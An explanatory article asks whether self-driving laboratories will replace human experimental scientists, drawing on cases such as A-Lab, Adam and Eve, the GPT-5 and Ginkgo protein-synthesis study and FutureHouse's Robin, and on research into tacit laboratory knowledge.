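# Will self-driving laboratories replace human experimental scientists?

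## How a self-driving laboratory works, and the case that it can replace scientists

In a self-driving laboratory, sometimes called an autonomous laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Most existing ones look for a good recipe, such as the temperature that gives the most product or the mixture that makes the most active catalyst. The idea predates the current wave of AI by decades. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) traces the first published system for improving a chemical reaction to 1988. That system used a robotic arm and a light-absorbance meter, and it raised the yield by adjusting the dose of one reagent and the reaction time.

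The claim that a laboratory can do science largely by itself is recent. Companies such as Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences are building laboratories that they expect to do this. Many experimentalists reply that people will still be needed because experiments take manual skill, written procedures are vague, and physical processes are slow. Who is right depends partly on which part of a scientist's work is in question, and the way these laboratories operate shows how that work divides into parts.

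### One turn of the closed loop

Engineers call the repeated cycle of choosing an experiment, running it, measuring the outcome and learning from it a closed loop. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) sets out its steps. For example, a chemist might want the highest yield from a reaction and let the laboratory vary the temperature and the amount of catalyst.

The software starts with a model built from everything the laboratory has measured so far. For each combination of temperature and catalyst, the model predicts a yield and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A selection rule uses these figures to pick the next combination. Another program turns the choice into a protocol, an ordered list of commands for the machines: dispense this volume, heat to that temperature, wait an hour, draw a sample. The robots carry out the commands. An instrument records a signal from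 the sample, and analysis software converts the signal into a yield. The software then updates the model with the new yield, and the cycle repeats. A robot that works through a fixed list of a thousand reactions is automated but not self-driving, because its results don't affect which reactions it runs next.

The selection rule most often comes from Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that weigh how good an experiment should turn out against how little the model can tell about it. One common version, the upper confidence bound, gives every candidate a score:

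score = predicted value + κ × uncertainty

The number κ (kappa) sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose the chemist's laboratory has two candidates left:

| Candidate | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score if κ = 2 | Score if κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, close to a recipe that already worked | 70% | 3 points | 76 | 71.5 |
| B, at a temperature nobody has tried | 60% | 10 points | 80 | 65 |

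With κ at 2, the laboratory runs B, even though A has the higher predicted yield, because B's yield is more uncertain. With κ at 0.5, it runs A. (The two tie when κ is about 1.43.) Suppose it runs B and measures a yield of 63%. The uncertainty there drops to perhaps 2 points and B's score falls to 67, so with κ still at 2, the laboratory runs A next. B's yield was disappointing, but the result still gave the model information about that temperature.

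This rule suits a search for the best recipe, but science has other aims. A chemist who wants to know how yield depends on temperature across the whole range, not just near the peak, needs experiments that improve the whole model. Computer scientists call this active learning. King gives the example of BATCHIE, a program that chooses which drug combinations to test. In a screen of 206 drugs on 16 cell lines, it made useful predictions after about 4 per cent of the possible experiments. If the aim is to decide between rival explanations, the software can assign a probability to each and look for the experiments that should separate them at the lowest expected cost. Finding the cheapest complete sequence of experiments is computationally intractable in general, so working systems approximate, for example by looking only a step or two ahead.

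In every version, people decide in advance what can vary. A system set up to vary temperature can rank temperatures, but it has no way to try light instead of heat. King notes that existing systems' actions usually come from a small vocabulary that people wrote, and that few researchers have worked on getting machines to invent new kinds of experiments.

### Adam and Eve

Ross King has been building such machines for longer than almost anyone. His group, then at Aberystwyth University in Wales, put its first "robot scientist", Adam, into service at the end of 2005. Adam investigated "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast, which the yeast clearly has but whose genes nobody had identified. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the method. The software held a logical model of yeast metabolism. For each orphan enzyme, it looked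 up the genes that code for the same enzyme in other organisms and searched yeast for similar ones. Each match became a hypothesis that the yeast gene codes for the enzyme. To test it, Adam took yeast that lacked the gene, added chemicals that ought to affect its growth if the hypothesis was right, and compared its growth with that of ordinary yeast. Adam could set up to a thousand experiments a day, each typically running for four days, and was designed to need people only to supply yeast strains and consumables.

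Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. The group checked three by hand and found support for another six in the literature. Adam also got one wrong. Its growth tests fitted the prediction that a certain gene makes the enzyme glutaminase. But the gene makes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, and that role could produce the same growth pattern, although the gene may do both jobs. Adam's model of yeast contained no regulators of that kind, so it could not form that hypothesis.

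Eve, the successor, screened drugs. Williams and colleagues reported in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (2015) that Eve had identified TNP-470, an anti-cancer compound, as a strong inhibitor of an enzyme from one of the parasites that cause malaria. In their economic modelling, letting software choose which compounds to test also did better than standard screening. *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target for the antimalarial action of triclosan* (2018) reported that Eve had screened about 1,600 approved drugs, and that triclosan, a common antibacterial, acts on the same type of enzyme.

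Adam tested explanations, whereas Eve searched for compounds that worked. Most self-driving laboratories today descend from Eve, which bears on whether they should be called scientists. King wrote in August 2026 that machines are better at searching large sets of possibilities, considering many hypotheses at once, watching experiments around the clock and repeating a formal protocol exactly. In King's view, people are still better at choosing important questions, noticing that a problem is badly framed, using unwritten laboratory know-how, improvising, and inventing instruments. King calls these "present tendencies rather than permanent boundaries", and adds that no existing system matches the breadth and independence of a first-rate human scientist.

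### Levels of autonomy, and three jobs

Researchers often describe progress with a five-level scale adapted from the one for driverless cars. In the version Tobias and Wahab use, a level-one machine helps with a single task, such as pipetting. At level two, software also does some of the intellectual work, for example planning a procedure. A level-three laboratory runs whole cycles and needs people only when something unusual happens. At level four, it also writes its own protocols and revises the hypotheses people gave it. At level five, people only set a broad goal and keep the machines stocked.

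The scale is imprecise enough that papers place the same laboratory at different levels. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to make inorganic powders and identifies them by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of X-rays a crystal scatters shows what it is. Tobias and Wahab put A-Lab at level four and say that nobody has reached level five. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, also put it at level four. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, treats it as a demonstration of level five, with a loop that runs "entirely independent of human supervision". King's own scale reserves level three for a system that selects, runs and analyses experiments within a question and a range of options that people fixed beforehand, which also describes A-Lab reasonably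 well.

Much of the disagreement arises because the scales measure different things. Le Houx rates laboratories by who runs and interprets the experiments. Tobias and Wahab describe another scheme that scores the robots and the software separately, and allows level five only if the software also decides which range of possibilities to search. A-Lab received its target materials from outside, so it falls short of level five under this scheme however well its robots work. A high level also does not imply good science. King points out that a level-three system may make an important discovery while a level-five system produces trivial or mistaken work.

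For the question of replacement it is more useful to ask which job the machine has taken. An experimental scientist does at least three:

- the handwork: preparing samples, operating instruments, moving things between them and putting right whatever goes wrong;
- choosing and interpreting experiments: deciding what to test next within a given question, and working out what the result means;
- deciding which questions matter: picking the problem, and dropping it when it stops being worth the effort.

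A laboratory can automate one part of research and leave the others to people. The robot Adam did nearly all of the handwork and also chose and interpreted its own experiments, but King's group decided that the missing yeast genes were worth investigating.

### The case for replacement

Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led a chemistry and materials team at Google DeepMind, founded Periodic Labs in 2025. Their launch statement, which Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) reproduces in part, gives the goal as "to create an AI scientist" and calls autonomous laboratories central to it. Fedus argued in an October 2026 podcast, covered by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus* (2026), that the laboratories are needed for their data. A machine-learning system becomes good at whatever its training data contain. AlphaFold,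 the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from decades of carefully measured protein structures, but materials science has nothing comparable. Two groups can run the same experiment and get different answers, papers leave out details that decide whether a synthesis works, and researchers rarely publish failures, so a model trained on this record learns almost entirely from successes.

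Fedus argues that an AI system cannot fix this by reading or thinking more. It might absorb all published knowledge, run simulations and arrive at several consistent accounts of a material, but only an experiment can show which one is true. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, where a proof checker can verify a system's proofs, but no program can certify that a new compound superconducts. *Investing in Periodic Labs*, by a16z, one of the company's backers, adds that published values for formation enthalpy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, are too noisy to train a model that predicts well. In Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026), Cubuk says that theory and simulation are not enough in solid-state physics.

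This argument is stronger as a case for giving AI a laboratory than for taking the people out of one. In September 2026 Periodic released Neon, a model with about a trillion parameters that the company trained further on its own laboratory data to read X-ray diffraction patterns. Neon outscored GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's benchmark for that task, which is real progress on interpreting experiments. But 机器之心 also reports that, early on, Periodic asked its scientists to wear cameras around the laboratory to record how experiments were going. They disliked it, and the company moved to voice notes and uploaded notebooks, which people still have to produce as they work. The same scientists soon had more data than they could make sense of and asked for help, so interpretation was the first task the company was pressed to automate.

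Lila Sciences states the broadest aim. Its chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, says Flagship Pioneering, a firm that founds biotechnology companies, created Lila out of the conviction that AI can run every step of the scientific method. *Welcoming New Partners in Our Mission to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (von Maltzahn, 2025) describes "AI Science Factories" in which models generate hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results thousands of times over. The experiments test the models' hypotheses, much as a proof checker tests mathematical proofs, and Lila trains its models on the results. By September 2025 its first factory had run hundreds of thousands of AI-driven experiments. In *The scientific sprint*, an interview with Brodsky, von Maltzahn defines scientific superintelligence as conducting the scientific method "at a level beyond human intelligence at every step".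 He cites as early evidence a set of hydrogen-production catalysts free of platinum-group metals, which Lila's platform found in four months when experts had expected it to take a decade.

Von Maltzahn also predicts there that within ten years practically all of science will "change hands". The explanation that follows describes a milder change than replacement, from science led by humans to science assisted by AI at every stage. Lila Sciences' later statement, *Scientific Superintelligence* (2026), compares the present to Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion in 1997 and describes AI performing the scientific method at superhuman speed and scale. The comparison makes AI's task in science look easier than it is, because the rules of chess define winning and a chess program never has to decide which questions matter.

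Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that AI can make that kind of decision. He argues in Brodsky's article that real breakthroughs come from people like Copernicus, who contradicted the accepted knowledge of his time, while AI models give us "a country of yes-men on servers". The new mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 makes it hard to argue that they only repeat what they have read, but it does not show that they can tell an important anomaly from the effect of a dirty sample.

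Investors have backed the advocates heavily. By October 2025, Periodic had raised $300 million, according to *AI Scientists Just Got $300M and a Robot Army* (Harvey, 2025), and Lila had raised $550 million, according to von Maltzahn.

Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, bases its case on the economics of laboratory work. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, its co-founder and chief executive Jason Kelly likens conventional laboratory robots to a subway, which takes no effort to ride but stops only at fixed places, and a scientist at a bench to a car, which can go anywhere but needs a driver. Kelly estimates that 99 per cent of laboratory work still happens at the bench, because each scientist wants a different combination of instruments and steps. Ginkgo wants to build the equivalent of a Waymo driverless taxi, which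 is both flexible and automatic. Kelly names two main obstacles: connecting perhaps a thousand kinds of instrument to one control system, and handling liquids that behave differently from one another. He regards both as engineering problems that Ginkgo has largely solved.

Kelly argues that the AI could outperform people without being more creative, and could "even be dumber than the scientists", because it can work day and night and because a hundred AI agents could exchange their raw data, failures included, at the end of every day. Human groups share only a selection of their data, in papers, every year or two. Kelly also puts reagents at under 5 per cent of research spending, with nearly all the rest going to people, space and other overheads. A robotic laboratory could raise the reagent share to 90 per cent and, by Kelly's estimate, produce about ten times as much data per dollar.

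If that is right, a machine could take over much of the choosing and interpreting even with worse judgement than a scientist's, as long as its judgement is adequate and it can make many more attempts. The argument is weakest where attempts are slow or expensive, or where nobody has said what counts as a good result. Kelly's comparison with driverless taxis also leaves people a role. The passenger still names the destination, and in Kelly's picture people can still read the weekly findings and order the agents to abandon a line of research. For now, about 50 Ginkgo scientists also send work to some 50 robots, and Kelly likens them to the engineers who sat in early driverless cars ready to grab control. The scientists once sent a sealed plate to a pipetting robot, which got stuck in the seal. Ginkgo now has its scientists describe the experiment in ordinary language, and an AI coding tool writes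 the robot's instructions.

### Builders who expect people to stay

Others who build these systems expect a different outcome. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Reshma Shetty, another of Ginkgo's founders, says that people chose the goal and limits of the experiment in which GPT-5 designed protein-making reactions for Ginkgo's robots. She adds that people "are still good at picking the scientific questions". Payel Das, a researcher at IBM, similarly says in Brodsky's article that experts define the problem and AI agents propose solutions. Both defend people's role in deciding which questions matter, but neither gives much reason to think that bench scientists will keep their jobs.

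FutureHouse, a research non-profit in San Francisco, and Edison Scientific, the company that grew out of it, have so far automated much of the work of choosing experiments and interpreting results, whereas a robotics firm would start with the physical work. FutureHouse's system Robin searches the literature, proposes biological experiments and interprets the data, but people still do the lab work. King lists the lack of a fully automated physical loop among the limits of systems of this type.

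Academic and government builders tend to base their arguments on what happens when things break. Le Houx works with large shared facilities such as neutron sources, where a research team may get only two to four days on an instrument and a mistake can wreck expensive equipment. Le Houx considers full autonomy an unacceptable risk at such facilities and wants to raise the researcher "from machine operator to experimental architect". Wu and colleagues, mostly at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, observe that current designs often assume near-perfect automation and stop when something goes wrong. Their solution is a robot arm that a person can steer remotely to finish an interrupted transfer, replace a missing vial holder or pick up a dropped vial. In these laboratories, people no longer do the routine manual work but remain on call for problems the automation can't handle.

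King takes a position between the two camps. In an interview with Tobias and Wahab, King said that seeing laboratories empty every evening was part of the motive for building the first robot scientist, and that for roughly the next ten years such machines would multiply scientists' output more than they would displace scientists. The machines could, for example, check other people's results, which few scientists have the time or incentive to do. King's colleagues have already used Eve to test published claims about breast-cancer cells, and found significant evidence that 43 of them were repeatable. In the 2026 survey, King accepts that some displacement is inevitable but expects a workforce with different skills, not simply a smaller one.

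In the same survey, King warns that a scientist working with a machine will not always beat the machine alone, citing a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Where the AI was already ahead, adding a person often made performance worse. King says the same happened in chess, where human advice helped while the programs were imperfect but could become useless or harmful as they improved. The case for keeping people therefore depends on what they still do better, and they may lose that advantage through lack of practice. Junior scientists learn to recognise a failed experiment by preparing samples and looking at raw data, which are among the first tasks that a self-driving laboratory automates.

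## What the main demonstrations showed, and how much people did

In the best-known demonstrations, machines and people divided the three jobs in quite different ways.

### A-Lab

Researchers can predict stable materials by computer much faster than anyone can make them, so the Berkeley group built A-Lab to speed up synthesis. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described its first campaign, which lasted 17 days, and originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 of its 58 target compounds. The corrected count is 36 of 57.

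People chose the targets by filtering the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures, for compounds that should be stable and survive in air. The laboratory then took over. For each target, one model searched the published literature for similar compounds and proposed up to five recipes, and a second proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. Software then estimated how much of the product was the target.

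If less than half of the product was the target material, an active-learning program planned another attempt. It recorded which pairs of ingredients had reacted, and it avoided routes through intermediate compounds that left little energy to drive the last step. For one calcium iron phosphate, a route through a different intermediate raised the yield by about 70 per cent.

Thirty of the 36 successes came from the first, literature-based recipes and didn't depend on this loop. The active learning improved the yield of nine targets, six of which had produced nothing before. Only 30 per cent of the 353 recipes worked, so much of A-Lab's record came from analogy with published chemistry and from trying again. When 17 targets failed, the group reground some of the samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more. The software could not choose to regrind a sample,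 a step any solid-state chemist would think of.

### Were the compounds new?

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, first replied that their critique contained errors and had not been peer reviewed. A journal published the critique in March 2024 as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Its main objection concerns disorder.

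Atoms in a crystal sit on a repeating set of sites. If a quarter of the metal sites hold nickel and the rest hold magnesium, the crystal is ordered when the nickel takes the same place in every repeat and disordered when the nickel atoms land at random. Crystallographers describe each metal site in the disordered crystal as one-quarter nickel. The calculations behind the Materials Project can't represent a fraction of an atom, so the database lists only ordered structures. Searching it for compounds missing from the catalogue of known crystals will therefore turn up ordered versions of disordered mixtures that chemists have been making for decades.

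Diffraction can sometimes tell the two apart, because ordering usually adds peaks to the pattern. The ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that the group obtained by regrinding, should show a peak at about 21 degrees. A-Lab's sample had none. Its dimensions also fit a random mixture. The repeating unit measures 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and in a mixture it shrinks roughly in proportion to the nickel. The figure for A-Lab's sample was 4.203:

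(4.214 − 4.203) ÷ (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

That is close to the one-quarter nickel in the formula, so the robots had made the right composition, but the product was a well-studied mixture rather than the predicted crystal.

For other compounds, the X-ray pattern can't show whether the target was made. Atoms scatter X-rays according to how many electrons they have, so tin and antimony, which are neighbours in the periodic table, scatter them almost equally. A-Lab reported an ordered oxide of lead, tin and antimony. Its predicted pattern is almost identical to that of a disordered version, a relative of the pigment Naples yellow that chemists described in the 1980s. A program that checks only whether the pattern fits the target will record a success for either version.

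Leeman and colleagues checked the 36 compounds that the original paper classed as full successes (not the same 36 as in the later count). They found no evidence of the predicted ordering in 24 of them. For 18, the model fitted the data very badly, for eight, the A-Lab group had fitted a different structure from the one predicted, and three were already in the catalogue. Some compounds had several of these faults. The critics worked from data they recovered from the paper's graphs and did not claim that their own fits were final. They also objected to A-Lab counting a synthesis as a success if the target made up more than half of the product. Chemists reporting a new material normally make it nearly pure so that they can measure its composition.

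In *Author Correction*, published in Nature in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that they had reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the platform's 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that they had used "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

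In the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it yields either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version, because the calculations cannot represent disorder. This is a fair test of whether a laboratory can make a requested composition, and A-Lab mostly passed it. But passing does not show that A-Lab discovered anything, and the critics were right about that. The two sides still disagree about the quality of the fits. Szymanski's team says that in all 36 cases they could fit the data satisfactorily only by including the target, and reviewers checked the reanalysis.

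Others have made the same mistake. Microsoft's MatterGen, a program that proposes new materials, suggested a tantalum chromium oxide that chemists then made. The oxide turned out to match a disordered compound that was reported in 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

Leeman and colleagues asked for a reliable AI tool for fitting diffraction patterns. Periodic Labs, whose co-founder Cubuk co-wrote the A-Lab paper, has since trained its Neon model for this step. A better fitting tool should catch bad fits and overlooked impurities, but it can't recover information that the pattern doesn't contain. To distinguish tin from antimony, a laboratory would also need software that detects the ambiguity and orders a different measurement.

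A-Lab now has an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, puts its pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher. People there refine the machines, set the direction and still help decide what to test next.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported a study in which a general-purpose language model chose the experiments. The study was on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria, keep the extract that contains the protein-making machinery, and add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, building blocks and a source of energy. The best mixture is hard to find because the ingredients interact. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from the brightness.

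*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 designed 480 plates covering 29,527 different mixtures. Each plate had 384 small wells and typically tested 78 mixtures four times each. Software rejected any design that Ginkgo's machines could not carry out. Robots dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates and measured the glow, and GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notebook entries and designed the next batch. The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with the previous record of $698 from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford.

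Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields:

| | Cost per litre | Yield (grams per litre) | Cost per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewett's recipe | $1,676 | 2.4 | $698 |
| Best GPT-5 recipe | about $1,283 | 3.04 | $422 |
| Change | −23% | +27% | −40% |

The new mixture costs 0.77 times as much per litre and yields 1.27 times as much protein, and 0.77 ÷ 1.27 is about 0.6.

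GPT-5 can't take credit for all of this, because people improved the experiment as it went along:

- During the first round, GPT-5's notes pointed out that the yields of supposedly identical reactions varied by more than 40 per cent. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions and reformulated others that were forming solid particles, which brought the typical variation down to 17 per cent.
- After the second round, they began buying extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested.
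- After the third, they switched to a different DNA template and improved the way they prepared the bacterial extract.
- For the fourth, they gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, data-analysis software, fuller measurements and the preprint describing Jewett's recipe.

The biggest jump in performance came in the fourth round, just after the new DNA and extract were introduced and at the same time as the new tools and the preprint, so nobody can separate their effects. The comparison also relies on Jewett's published figures. To isolate GPT-5's contribution, the team would have had to run Jewett's recipe with Ginkgo's improved extract and DNA, or have people or an ordinary optimisation program search for a better recipe with the same materials.

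Bacterial extract and DNA make up over 90 per cent of the cost of Jewett's mixture. Everything else cost $60 per gram of protein in that recipe and $26 in the new work, or roughly $144 and $79 per litre, which accounts for about $65 of the $393 saved on each litre. Most of the rest comes from using less extract (25 per cent of the volume instead of 30) and less DNA. GPT-5 did not adjust either amount, because Ginkgo's staff had fixed both in the robots' protocol. Its recipes did, however, get more protein out of less extract.

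The best evidence for GPT-5's own contribution is what it suggested before it saw the preprint. It noted that nucleoside triphosphates, the energy-rich building blocks of RNA, were a dominant cost. From general knowledge of biochemistry, it suggested trying the cheaper monophosphates, along with ribose and potassium phosphate, all of which turned out to be central to Jewett's recipe.

Buntz reports that Jewett, whose record the system beat, told Nature the winning recipe was "broadly similar" to his own. Jewett added that it was hard to know how much his laboratory's published work had helped. He also says, in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, "Honestly, it's a pretty big deal."

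People also did some of the work by hand. They prepared and loaded materials, and they retested the best recipes of the fourth round in 2-millilitre tubes, where the $422 recipe set its record. Tubes let in more oxygen than the robots' small wells, and in the wells that recipe yielded only 0.29 grams per litre, barely more than Jewett's estimated 0.25. Another GPT-5 recipe cost $430 per gram in tubes and yielded 0.72 grams per litre in the wells, nearly three times Jewett's figure. The yield in the wells matters more to a laboratory that wants to run the process on robots.

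GPT-5 rarely made mistakes that reached the robots. Smith and colleagues found two fundamentally flawed plates out of 480. In one, a unit error meant that two sugars were the only ingredients added to each well. In the other, GPT-5's design called for more ingredients than the volume allowed. Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model had set the amount of water to a negative number, and Ginkgo's staff ran the reactions anyway at a slightly larger volume. These figures exclude designs that failed the automatic checks. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed, to allow for those failures.

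In some rounds, the team had a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, grade the designs before choosing which to run. The top recipes came from designs with both high and low grades, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without grading. This gives some support to Kelly's argument that many adequate attempts can make up for limited judgement.

It is unclear how far the result generalises. The team tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins and could see six on a standard gel. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the reliance on one protein and one system as a limitation, and says that improving protocols and handling reagents still required experienced people.

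### Robin

FutureHouse's Robin divided the work differently, in that AI did the intellectual work and people did the bench work. Its developers, Ghareeb and colleagues, entered the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping the cells that support the retina to clear away debris, which they do less well in this disease. It then suggested drugs that might have this effect and a way to test them on cultured cells.

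FutureHouse's scientists ran the tests, and Robin analysed the data. One of the first drugs to work blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin proposed a follow-up experiment to see which genes the drug switched on, and its analysis found increased activity in ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. In the next round it suggested ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of debris more than the first drug had. It is a reasonable candidate for further testing, but results in cultured cells don't show whether it would help a patient.

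| | Handwork | Choosing and interpreting experiments | Deciding the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Robots, with some regrinding by hand | Software; people later rechecked every diffraction pattern | People |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Mostly robots; people prepared materials and ran tube tests | Mostly GPT-5; people changed the materials and protocol between rounds | People |
| Robin | People | Robin | People chose the disease; Robin chose the approach |

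None of these three systems carried out the whole scientific method autonomously, something Lila Sciences says its platform does. Robin came closest to choosing its own research direction, but it had no robots.

### Systems that did one part of the work

Language models began directing chemistry experiments in 2023. Coscientist, from Carnegie Mellon University, used GPT-4 to look up procedures, write code for a liquid-handling robot and run two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms. People carried plates between machines but made none of the decisions. ChemCrow, from a group in Switzerland and the United States, gave GPT-4 specialist chemistry tools and used a robotic platform to make an insect repellent and three catalysts. Both systems carried out known kinds of chemistry. King notes that such systems depend heavily on how people word their instructions and can damage equipment when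 a plan is wrong.

GNoME, a Google DeepMind program, predicted about 2.2 million new crystal structures in 2023, and the A-Lab group checked its own targets against DeepMind's data. Experimentalists were unconvinced by GNoME's predictions. Leeman and colleagues examined a small part of its output and found the same problem with disorder. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) found little sign of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Cubuk, who worked on GNoME, later discussed it with Fedus, and they drew a practical lesson from it. GNoME used active learning but no language model, whereas 机器之心 reports that Periodic combines language models, simulation and a physical laboratory.

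Google's AI co-scientist uses several AI agents to propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, which people then test. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a question his group had spent years on. Within two days, it produced a top hypothesis that matched the group's unpublished answer. Penadés was astonished, but also said that the parts of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together. Combining them was useful, but his group had supplied the question and many of the parts.

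## Whether laboratory skill can be automated

People did at least some of the bench work behind A-Lab, the GPT-5 study and Robin. Many experimentalists expect people to keep doing it, because much of what makes an experiment succeed is tacit knowledge, skill that people use but cannot fully write down. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and the best-known study of it is about a laser.

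### Copying the TEA laser

In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much beyond half that. At such pressures, an electric current tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser avoided this by sending very short pulses across the tube rather than along it. Someone who had built one before could build the simplest version in a few days.

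For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, and at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone from it. Many failed at first and had to go back for more help. Another British group made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run or find out why, and gave up.

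Some gaps in the written record were deliberate. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other gaps existed because the builders did not know which details mattered. One group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which everyone then considered insignificant. A visitor from the Canadian laboratory noticed this only because of long experience.

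The builders also passed on requirements that turned out to be unnecessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the curved electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to do this spent perhaps six months and £2,000 before finding it impossible. Another British laboratory made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one made a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

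The problem can last much longer than it did with the laser. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. No one in the West could repeat the result until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

### Unwritten skill and unwritable skill

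Once someone has noticed that the transformer's inductance matters, they can write it down in one line, and a robot can follow that line as well as a person can. Knowledge of this kind delays automation only until somebody discovers it or agrees to share it. Only knowledge that nobody can write down would be a lasting barrier.

Collins thinks such knowledge exists. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans distinguish the bodily skill of building and handling equipment from collective tacit knowledge. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community rather than to any one member, as Taber (2013) explains in a review of an earlier book by Collins. It includes a field's sense of what counts as a successful experiment. The dispute over which of A-Lab's products counted as successes was partly about such a standard.

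Bodily skill is a weaker barrier to automation than collective knowledge. People learn to ride a bicycle by practising, even though nobody can fully describe how to do it, and a robot with the right sensors can practise too. Collective knowledge is harder for a machine to acquire by practice, because success depends on whether other scientists accept the result.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, has estimated how long different laboratory skills take to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, base the estimates on their team's own experience, about 60 years in total:

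| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and keeping samples sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a whole protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures, such as contamination | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

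People usually picture the skills at the top when they say that laboratory work needs good hands. The skills at the bottom depend more on judgement, and a self-driving laboratory needs them when it stops working.

### Where automated laboratories still need people

For years, chemists have wanted to go straight from a computer's plan to a finished compound. Derek Lowe, a columnist for Science, described the hope behind one project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a system that makes new compounds "with a minimum of human intervention" (quoted in MIT News). In MIT's 2019 version, software proposed a series of reactions and a robotic arm assembled the equipment to run them. Between these steps, chemists had to turn the proposal into a usable recipe, sometimes by running experiments to determine the concentrations and temperatures. The MIT chemist Timothy Jamison told MIT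 News that published chemistry did not contain enough information for a machine to skip this step.

A-Lab gets its recipes without that help, but its robots still get stuck. According to Sisson, work halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and the robots cannot always restart it. If this happens at night, a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, logs in from bed, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team also had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it, because its makers had assumed a person would press the button.

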